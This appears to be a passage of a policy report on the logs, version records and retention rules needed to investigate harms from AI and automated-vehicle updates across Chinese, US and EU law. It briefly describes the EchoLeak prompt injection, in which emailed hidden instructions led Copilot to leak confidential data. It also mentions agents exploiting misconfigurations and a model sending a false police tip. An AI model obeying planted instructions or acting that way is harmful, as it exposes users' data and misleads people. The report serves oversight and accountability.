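The standard allows two types of recorder. The consultation draft, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, gives these minimum requirements, some of which may differ in the final version:

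| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Up to 15 seconds before and 5 seconds after a crash or a request for hard braking | Everything while the automated system is active |
| Minimum storage | 5 events | 8 hours |
| Short entries, such as the system switching on or off | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Both types also save images or video from outside the car, the system's steering and driving commands, and the type, position and speed of at least nine nearby objects. They save the object data ten times a second. In the Tempe crash, this data would have shown how Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

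The recorder would have been less useful for investigating Waymo's school-bus fault. A car that drives past a bus without crashing or braking hard would leave no detailed record on a Type I recorder. A Type II recorder would save a record of the incident, but a robotaxi in constant use could overwrite it the same day. Neither type has to save the software's predictions of other road users' paths, and Waymo traced its fault to those predictions.

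The draft requires a record of the recorder's software version but not the driving software's, so investigators would have to find out separately which release of the driving software was running.

A Supreme People's Court opinion of 7 September 2026 allows Chinese courts to demand true and complete event records from manufacturers, operators and others who hold them, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, an unofficial guide from 2026. A proposed traffic law would let police obtain the records too. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, the manufacturer would have to prove that the automated system was not responsible.

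These rules mostly leave out driver assistance systems, which were in use in many of the crashes that investigators have had to explain. A separate Chinese standard will set data-recording requirements for these systems from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

### What carmakers must report in the United States

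In the US, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires crash reports from the manufacturers and operators named in an attached list. It covers both driver assistance and self-driving systems. It doesn't require vehicles to have a recorder, and neither do the Part 563 rules on event data recorders. The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025.

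They must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For self-driving systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and many minor collisions. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the 2025 amendment significantly eased some of these duties.

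The form has a field for the version of the automated system, which someone investigating an update needs. But the company can ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential, along with its description of the crash and whether the car was operating within its intended conditions. If NHTSA agrees, the public can still count the crashes but can't sort them by version.

The order also doesn't cover incidents without a crash, so it would have excluded most of Waymo's illegal passes and most of the 25,900 reports of Teslas braking for no reason. It doesn't require companies to report mileage either, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate from the crash reports alone.

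It also does not require companies to keep the logs from a reported crash. Another US rule, Part 576, requires carmakers to keep, for at least five years, records of malfunctions that may affect safety. Those records arguably include the vehicle data behind a known malfunction, but the rule is much less likely to cover the log of a car whose fault nobody has noticed yet.

### Six months of logs under the EU AI Act

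The general logging rule in the EU's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit and policing, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems are working. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation using the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

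Article 12 does not specifically require each log to include the software version. But for ten years after putting a system on the market, providers must keep technical documentation that includes its version and the relevant changes they have made to it. An investigator could match the time of an incident to that history if the company also knew when each release reached the user. Authorities can ask for the logs and the documentation, but an injured person usually needs a court or another law to get them.

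None of this applies yet. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rules will also leave out much of the harm investigators have studied so far, because a general chatbot such as ChatGPT isn't normally classed as high-risk and cars fall mostly under their own approval rules.

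Even where the six-month requirement applies, it can be too short. Adam Raine first wrote to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late autumn 2024, and his parents sued the following August. If OpenAI had deleted each message after six months, the first of those messages would have been gone before the lawsuit.

### Who has to report an incident?

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. Separate duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. The main duties compare as follows:

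| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | With the postponed high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 2 August 2025 |
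| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| US standing order on crashes | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for minor ones | 16 June 2025 (current version) |

Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved. They also agree to identify the model, describe the outputs that contributed to the harm, and keep the information they gather for at least five years. This is probably the best existing rule for connecting a chatbot to an injury, but two updates of a model may share a name, and the code doesn't require companies to store every conversation.

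SB 53 covers far fewer cases. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its definition of a critical safety incident focuses on catastrophes. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. They also include a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count, and the Medicare breach, which injured nobody, might not either.

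The company must give California the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The company doesn't have to name the release involved. California's public-records law doesn't cover these reports, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on the anonymised summaries that the state must publish each year from 2027. After amendments to the RAISE Act, New York's definitions largely follow California's, but its reporting deadline is shorter.

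SB 53 helps outsiders date some changes. When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the release date. A smaller update, such as the April 2025 one to GPT-4o, might not count as a substantial modification.

Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports would show whether referrals were becoming more common, but investigators can't use a yearly total to separate the effects of one update from those of the next. The total also doesn't show how many conversations called for a referral.

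### Reporting an incident does not preserve its logs

A company can report an incident on time and still delete the evidence needed to explain it. The authority may learn that someone died and which product was involved, but the company may delete the conversation, sensor data or previous software version on its normal schedule. Injury reports for medical devices have the same weakness.

The AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk systems. Article 73 requires a provider investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The provider can then make the change, which makes sense when people are in danger, because nobody should have to leave a harmful release running to preserve evidence. But the article doesn't expressly require the provider to save a working copy of the old release first. And because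 its wording refers to alterations made as part of an investigation, a routine update that happened to replace the faulty version might not breach it.

Investigations can outlast the six-month minimum retention period for logs. NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo and school buses took more than a year, and its inquiry into phantom braking took more than four. An authority that waited until the end of either inquiry to request logs kept for only six months would have been far too late.

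In US courts, a company's duty to preserve evidence begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. This duty protects far more evidence than the incident-reporting laws do, but it depends on someone recognising the risk of a lawsuit early enough.

Sometimes a court order in an unrelated case preserves the data. In May 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally erases deleted chats within 30 days and that the order ended on 26 September. The order may therefore have saved some conversations from the time of the sycophantic update.

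### What Congress is considering

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.
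- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act could help investigators most, because an evaluator inside a company might see a change before it reached users and learn which records existed. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it this month, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

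### Europe's new liability rules

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, companies can lose a case if they refuse to produce evidence, though the directive doesn't set how long they must keep logs. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products.

The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or on the company's servers, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety, if the update was within its control. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health.

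The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Someone who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

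Under Article 10, the court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use. The court must presume a causal link if the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect. It must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

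### A cyclist's claim

Suppose a carmaker sells a new car in Spain in March 2027. On 1 June it sends out an update to the car's driver assistance. Three days later the car hits a cyclist called Ana at 48 km/h and breaks her hip. The event data recorder shows the brakes came on only when the car was about 6 metres from her, although stopping from that speed takes about 13 metres of firm braking. Other owners have complained since 1 June that their cars brake late for cyclists.

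Ana probably has enough to make her claim plausible. Her lawyers ask for the car's log, the time it installed the update, the results of braking tests on the old and new versions, and the number of cyclist collisions per million kilometres on each. The directive's recitals allow a court to order a company to compile new documents from data it already holds, so the carmaker can't object merely because it hasn't compiled these figures. It is less clear that a court could order the carmaker to run a new replay, since that would create new evidence rather than organise existing data.

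The carmaker might disclose tests in which the old version began to brake 15 metres from a cyclist and the new version began at 6 metres. These tests would be strong evidence that the update made the car more dangerous and that the old version would have stopped in time. They wouldn't be enough to prove a defect, because under the directive a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. The court would still have to decide what safety people could expect. If both versions began to brake at 6 metres, Ana could still argue that the car had been defective since March.

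If the carmaker has the test results and refuses to hand them over, the court must presume that the car was defective. A collision with a cyclist is typical of late braking, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the collision. The carmaker could still win by proving, for example, that Ana had swerved into the road 5 metres ahead of the car, too close for any version to stop.

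Ana's case would be hardest if the carmaker had deleted the log under its normal schedule before anyone made a claim. The disclosure rule covers evidence at the company's disposal, so the carmaker could argue that it isn't withholding anything. Ana would then need to rely on the provision for excessive difficulty and show that a defect or a causal link was likely. The owners' complaints would help, though publicity might have prompted some of them. A rise from 10 to 15 collisions per million uses would probably not be enough by itself, because it doesn't establish what caused any single injury.

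A log kept for six months could be deleted long before the time limits for a lawsuit expire. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and the company's liability normally lasts ten years from when the product went on the market.

If the carmaker had sold the car in November 2026, the old directive, which lacks these disclosure rules and presumptions, would normally apply. But under the new directive's recitals, a product counts as newly placed on the market when an update substantially modifies it. Ana could argue that the June update was such a modification, and the parties might then spend months disputing how large the change was before addressing whether it hurt her.

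A chatbot company facing a similar claim could argue that its chatbot's replies are information, like the text of a book, and so are not a product under the directive's recitals. The injured person would answer that the defect is in the software that produced the replies. Courts have not yet decided this question under the new directive.

A court can also use a presumption to hold a company liable when no one has established what its update did. This is fair to an injured person who can't get the evidence, but it limits what other investigators can conclude from the judgment. If Ana wins because the carmaker withheld its tests, her case doesn't show that the June release brakes later than the one before it.

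## What records should developers be required to keep?

To find out what an update did, investigators need records that the company made before the harm happened. Researchers have proposed lists of such records for AI agents and robots.

### From possible causes to records

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out which record would test each possible cause of an incident. They distinguish system factors (how the developer trained and set up the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (flaws in how it noticed, interpreted or acted on its inputs).

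Their main example is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it, but the public accounts don't explain why Copilot obeyed:

| Kind of cause | Possible cause in EchoLeak | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
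| System factor | Copilot's filters missed the malicious input or the harmful output | Documentation and change logs for the filters, including Microsoft's fix |
| Contextual factor | Something in the email triggered the failure | The email as Copilot received it, and the prompts built from it |
| Cognitive error | Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's request, or recognised them and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning |

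Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should only keep. The incident report would give the exact model and system version, basic details of the agent's tools, and a redacted log. The company would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it. It would also keep a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. For each new model version, it would log changes to the training data, training methods and surrounding software. Investigators of a serious incident could ask to run the same version in the same environment.

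This list is well suited to explaining a single incident. It is less suited to showing that an update caused harm, because it doesn't include when each user received each version or how much each version was used. Investigators could calculate both from complete logs, but only until the company deleted them. Anthropic's default retention period in 2025 was 30 days.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes preserving records of who approved a design change, which risks they assumed and which safeguards they relied on. For the sycophantic GPT-4o update, such a record would show what OpenAI's managers knew of the expert testers' doubts when they approved the release.

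### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in 2017. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes this "ethical black box" as a device that records all relevant data, including the internal states of any software that applies ethical rules to the robot's decisions. An investigator could then see what the robot did and why it chose a harmful action.

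*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a rugged unit that time-stamps the robot's sensor inputs, movements and internal status, and overwrites the oldest records when it is full. (For comparison, aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours.) A draft standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), allows a software module instead of a separate device and covers near misses as well as accidents.

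Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) tried the idea in a mock accident, described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. One volunteer wore a powered exoskeleton, and others played witnesses and investigators. The investigators interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, then considered their accounts alongside the recorder's data. Real cases also need both kinds of evidence. A recorder in the Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 12 January could show that the remote assistant gave a wrong answer, but investigators would need to interview the assistant to find out why.

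A black box would capture much more than a car's event data recorder, but it is a poor model for chatbots because it overwrites old data. A recorder that holds one day of data, which is enough to investigate a collision, would have erased most of the conversations in which a delusion developed over three weeks.

### Keeping the version as well as its name

A log is much less useful if nobody can tell which model version produced the output it records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a piece of behaviour and the model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving system behind it. For a chatbot, this could be a signed code attached to every reply. A family with a saved conversation could then establish which version produced each message.

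Engineers can already keep such records inside a company. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, explains that several versions can run under one service name, so a file stored with each set of weights identifies the version. As soon as each stage of training finishes, it adds its settings and source version to the record, before anyone can change or forget them.

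The identifier also has to cover models the developer gets from others. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes whether a hiring system's logs record each call to an outside model, along with the model's output and version. Without these records, an employer could fully document its own software and still miss a supplier's update to the model.

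An identifier doesn't let anyone run the old version. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) report a median of 16.4 months from release to retirement for 22 models from three providers. The EU's new product-liability rules give people three years to sue, so a claimant could easily find that the model has already been retired.

A model's replacement may behave quite differently. The study had several models approve or decline the same 50 cases. Groq, a company that hosts models, recommended GPT-OSS 120B as one replacement for Llama 3.3 70B, and the two gave different answers in 19 cases, or 38 percent. Chance explains little of that gap, since answers rarely changed when the researchers repeated a case on the same model. But the researchers had given the two models different length limits and reasoning settings, which may account for part of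 it.

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). That is enough time for an investigator to request access or run a replay if they already know the model is relevant.

### Who would use the records?

Companies could keep all of these records and still be the only ones to examine them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The brief's example is an incident in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

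*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on one proposal in Congress for such a body. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a recommendation by The Future Society, a non-profit, for a legal right of access to incident data. It contrasts enforceable rights with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access and a right to publish. The companies would agree to this voluntarily, so a contract rather than a law would protect the evaluators' access.

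The US government has started with voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST and the security agencies NSA and CISA, includes "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence" among ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies also define near misses, in which an agent came close to breaking out of its limits. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that a draft European standard on logging was open for public comment until 20 August. That standard could fill a gap in the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to investigate serious incidents but doesn't specify which records they should use.

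### Five records

The next table combines these proposals with the evidence that was missing or decisive in real investigations. No law or single proposal contains the whole list, and the retention periods are judgements. A "unit" is one car, device or account, and a "hold" is an instruction not to delete particular records while someone may need them.

| Record | Question it answers | Case in which it was missing or decisive | Keep for | Who may read it |
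|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change log, with the date each release reached each unit | Did the change arrive before the harm? | Waymo: outsiders couldn't tell which cars had the school-bus fix | 10 years | Everyone for release dates; the unit's owner or user, regulators and courts for its own dates |
| Exposure counts for each version, by week | Did harm become more frequent? | Autosteer: missing mileage undermined NHTSA's 40 percent claim. TruDi: the number of operations is unknown | 10 years | Everyone |
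| Version identifier in every log | Which version produced this behaviour? | Raine: the family must show which GPT-4o update reached Adam's account | 3 years, in an index without the conversations | The user or their estate, regulators, courts |
| Incident trace | What did the system detect, decide and do? | Tempe: Uber's logs revealed the faults. *Benavides*: Tesla did not produce the snapshot | 6 months, longer under a hold | The injured person or their estate, regulators, courts |
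| Old version, with its prompts, filters and settings | Would the previous version have done the same? | GPT-4o: OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT ten days after a court coordinated 12 cases | 3 years after withdrawal, longer under a hold | Independent experts, who can run it but not copy it |

The ten-year periods match the usual limit on a company's liability under the EU's new rules, and the three-year periods match the time a claimant normally has to sue.

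The change log and exposure counts matter most for general causation. They are also the least intrusive records, because investigators can use them to compare two versions without reading anyone's conversations. For specific causation, investigators need both the trace, which shows what happened, and the old version, so they can replay the trace on it and test whether the update made the difference.

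The table leaves out training data, although Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers document it. Without that documentation, investigators can still show that a version behaves worse than the previous one, though engineers may need it to understand why.

### Privacy and the order to keep deleted chats

The order in The New York Times's copyright case required OpenAI to keep far more than the records listed in the table. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data", even if users had deleted their chats. She wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

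OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. The judge had already declined to change it. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that she thought it was too early to decide whether the burden was proportionate.

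The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use of the API. It applied even to conversations that users had deleted, such as a teenager's conversation about suicide. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers whose contracts say that OpenAI stores nothing.

On 9 October the judge approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI said it would keep some data from April to September 2025, excluding conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that only a small legal and security team would have access. OpenAI says it can use this data only to meet legal obligations. It is unclear whether a court would let an injured user's lawyers see that user's data.

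The order preserved months of conversations from hundreds of millions of people for a copyright dispute, but an investigator of one death usually needs the records of only one account. This supports keeping records for a short period by default, and holding particular records longer once someone reports an injury, a regulator asks, or the company's own safety system flags a conversation. Companies already make such exceptions. Anthropic keeps conversations that break its usage rules for up to two years, according to Ezell and colleagues.

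If OpenAI's default retention period had been six months, a hold triggered by its own flags would have kept the messages that its system flagged on Adam Raine's account from December 2024. But such a hold would miss conversations that the system doesn't flag. Someone who believes, as Allan Brooks did, that he has made a great mathematical discovery may never write anything alarming enough to trigger one.

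Incidents can also take a long time to surface. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic didn't detect it until late September. Logs kept for only 30 days would have been gone by then. Keeping them for six months would have been enough for this incident, but not for the January incident that Anthropic found in August.

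A hold can't recover a conversation that the user deleted more than a month earlier, or one that the company never stored. Extending the default period would preserve more of these conversations, but it would also mean keeping more private conversations from people who weren't harmed. Removing names would only partly protect their privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can still be identifiable in such data, and someone who tells a chatbot about their illness, job and home town can probably be identified from those details.

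### What would it cost to store?

Text is cheap to keep. Suppose that a chatbot has 800 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did in October 2025, and that each exchanges 20 messages and replies a week. If one exchange takes 4 kilobytes (about 700 words), the total is:

800 million × 20 × 4 kilobytes = 64 terabytes a week

64 terabytes × 26 weeks × 3 copies = about 5,000 terabytes

At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing six months of conversations costs about $100,000 a month. Even if the true volume were ten times as large, a company of that size could afford it. Security, legal review and answering requests would probably cost more than the storage.

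The version index is even smaller. If each entry holds an account number, a time and a version in 100 bytes, three years of entries take about 250 terabytes per copy. Old models are also cheap to store. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and costs $40 a month to keep. Running it again is expensive because it needs suitable chips and the original serving software. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were in that software, so the weights alone would not have reproduced them.

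Robotaxis are another matter. Suppose that each of the 2,895 cars in NHTSA's Waymo query drives 15 hours a day, with sensors that produce 100 megabytes a second:

| What the company keeps for six months | Terabytes | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| All sensor data | 2.8 million | $57 million |
| Only what the software detected, predicted and decided, at 100 kilobytes a second | 2,800 | $57,000 |
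| One minute of sensor data for each of 5,000 school-bus encounters a week | 780 | $16,000 |

These figures are for a single copy. The six-month period in the table of records is therefore unrealistic for raw sensor data, though not for the software's decisions. A log of decisions would have contained the predictions that Waymo blamed for its school-bus fault. Investigators would still need the sensor data to replay an incident through an older version, and a company can't know which clips to save for a hazard it hasn't anticipated.

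A random sample of users' conversations can show whether signs of harm became more common after an update. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, so a random sample of a million users would include about 700 of them. If another sample of a million after an update included 840, the ratio would be 1.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.33. A sample of this size could therefore reveal a 20 percent rise without anyone storing the other 799 million users' conversations. It would rarely help a particular family, because any one user has only a 1 in 800 chance of being in a given week's sample.

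### Tampering

A company under investigation controls most of the evidence, so outsiders need a way to check that nobody has altered it. Engineers can make this possible with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code. If every log entry includes the hash of the one before, nobody can change an old entry without also changing all the later hashes. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so it should deposit the latest hash with an outside body every day.

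In *Benavides*, a deposited hash of the collision snapshot would have been early evidence that Tesla had received the file. When the plaintiffs' hacker recovered the car's copy in 2024, the plaintiffs could also have used the hash to check that it matched the one on Tesla's servers. But the hash could not have restored the data. A chain of hashes doesn't stop users from deleting their conversations, because a company can erase the text and keep the hash.

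The chain can't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the system logged everything it did. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, so an agent's log should be kept on a system that the agent can't reach. The best check on an incomplete log is a record that the company doesn't control. Austin's bus cameras and the server behind Australia's Medicare portal provided such records.

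### Trade secrets

Developers have good reason to object to sending detailed change logs or model weights to every claimant. A log can reveal how a company trains its models, and a rival who obtained the weights could run the model without paying to develop it.

Investigators rarely need their own copies, though. Ezell and colleagues suggest they work at the company's offices or through a special interface. For example, a court-appointed expert could replay a dangerous conversation on both versions without seeing the weights. The expert should first compare the hash of the weights with one deposited at release, so that the company can't substitute a better-behaved model. If the parties don't trust the company to keep the old version, an independent custodian could store it, but keeping many valuable models in one place would attract thieves.

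Sealed records help the regulators and courts that can open them, but everyone else has to depend on their competence. NHTSA had the Autosteer spreadsheet from the start, but its mistake became public only because a small company sued for the data. Outsiders still can't check NHTSA's confidential count of Waymo's school-bus incidents. The table of records therefore lists exposure counts as public. A weekly total of mileage by version reveals little about how the software works, though carmakers may say it is commercially sensitive.

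### The fear of lawsuits

Company lawyers may see every record as evidence a future plaintiff could use. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can show when the company discovered a fault and what its engineers knew. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, product liability for software may make it even harder for companies to collect incidents. If the law allows companies to keep logs but doesn't require it, the company that keeps the fewest may be the hardest to sue.

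A duty that applied to every developer would remove that advantage. Lawmakers could also protect some of the records. GovAI recommends testing safe harbours, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and honestly. A sensible safe harbour would protect an engineer's written opinion of why a car drove past a school bus, but not the car's log or the date of the update.

Even that limited protection could weaken injured people's lawsuits. Punitive damages, like those in *Benavides*, punish a company's conduct, and internal opinions are often the best evidence of what the company knew. Lawmakers would have to decide whether earlier warnings justify weakening some lawsuits, and a pilot scheme would give them evidence of how many more incidents companies report.

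The duty would also need a serious penalty. Tesla had to repay the cost of retrieving the evidence in *Benavides*, but that penalty would hardly deter a company from deliberately losing evidence in a case worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Courts could instead presume, unless the company proves otherwise, that a missing record would have supported the injured person's case. That would make deletion riskier, though it could also punish a company that lost records because its server failed.

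Records can protect companies as well, as the recorded accelerator position did for Tesla after the fatal crash in Katy, Texas.
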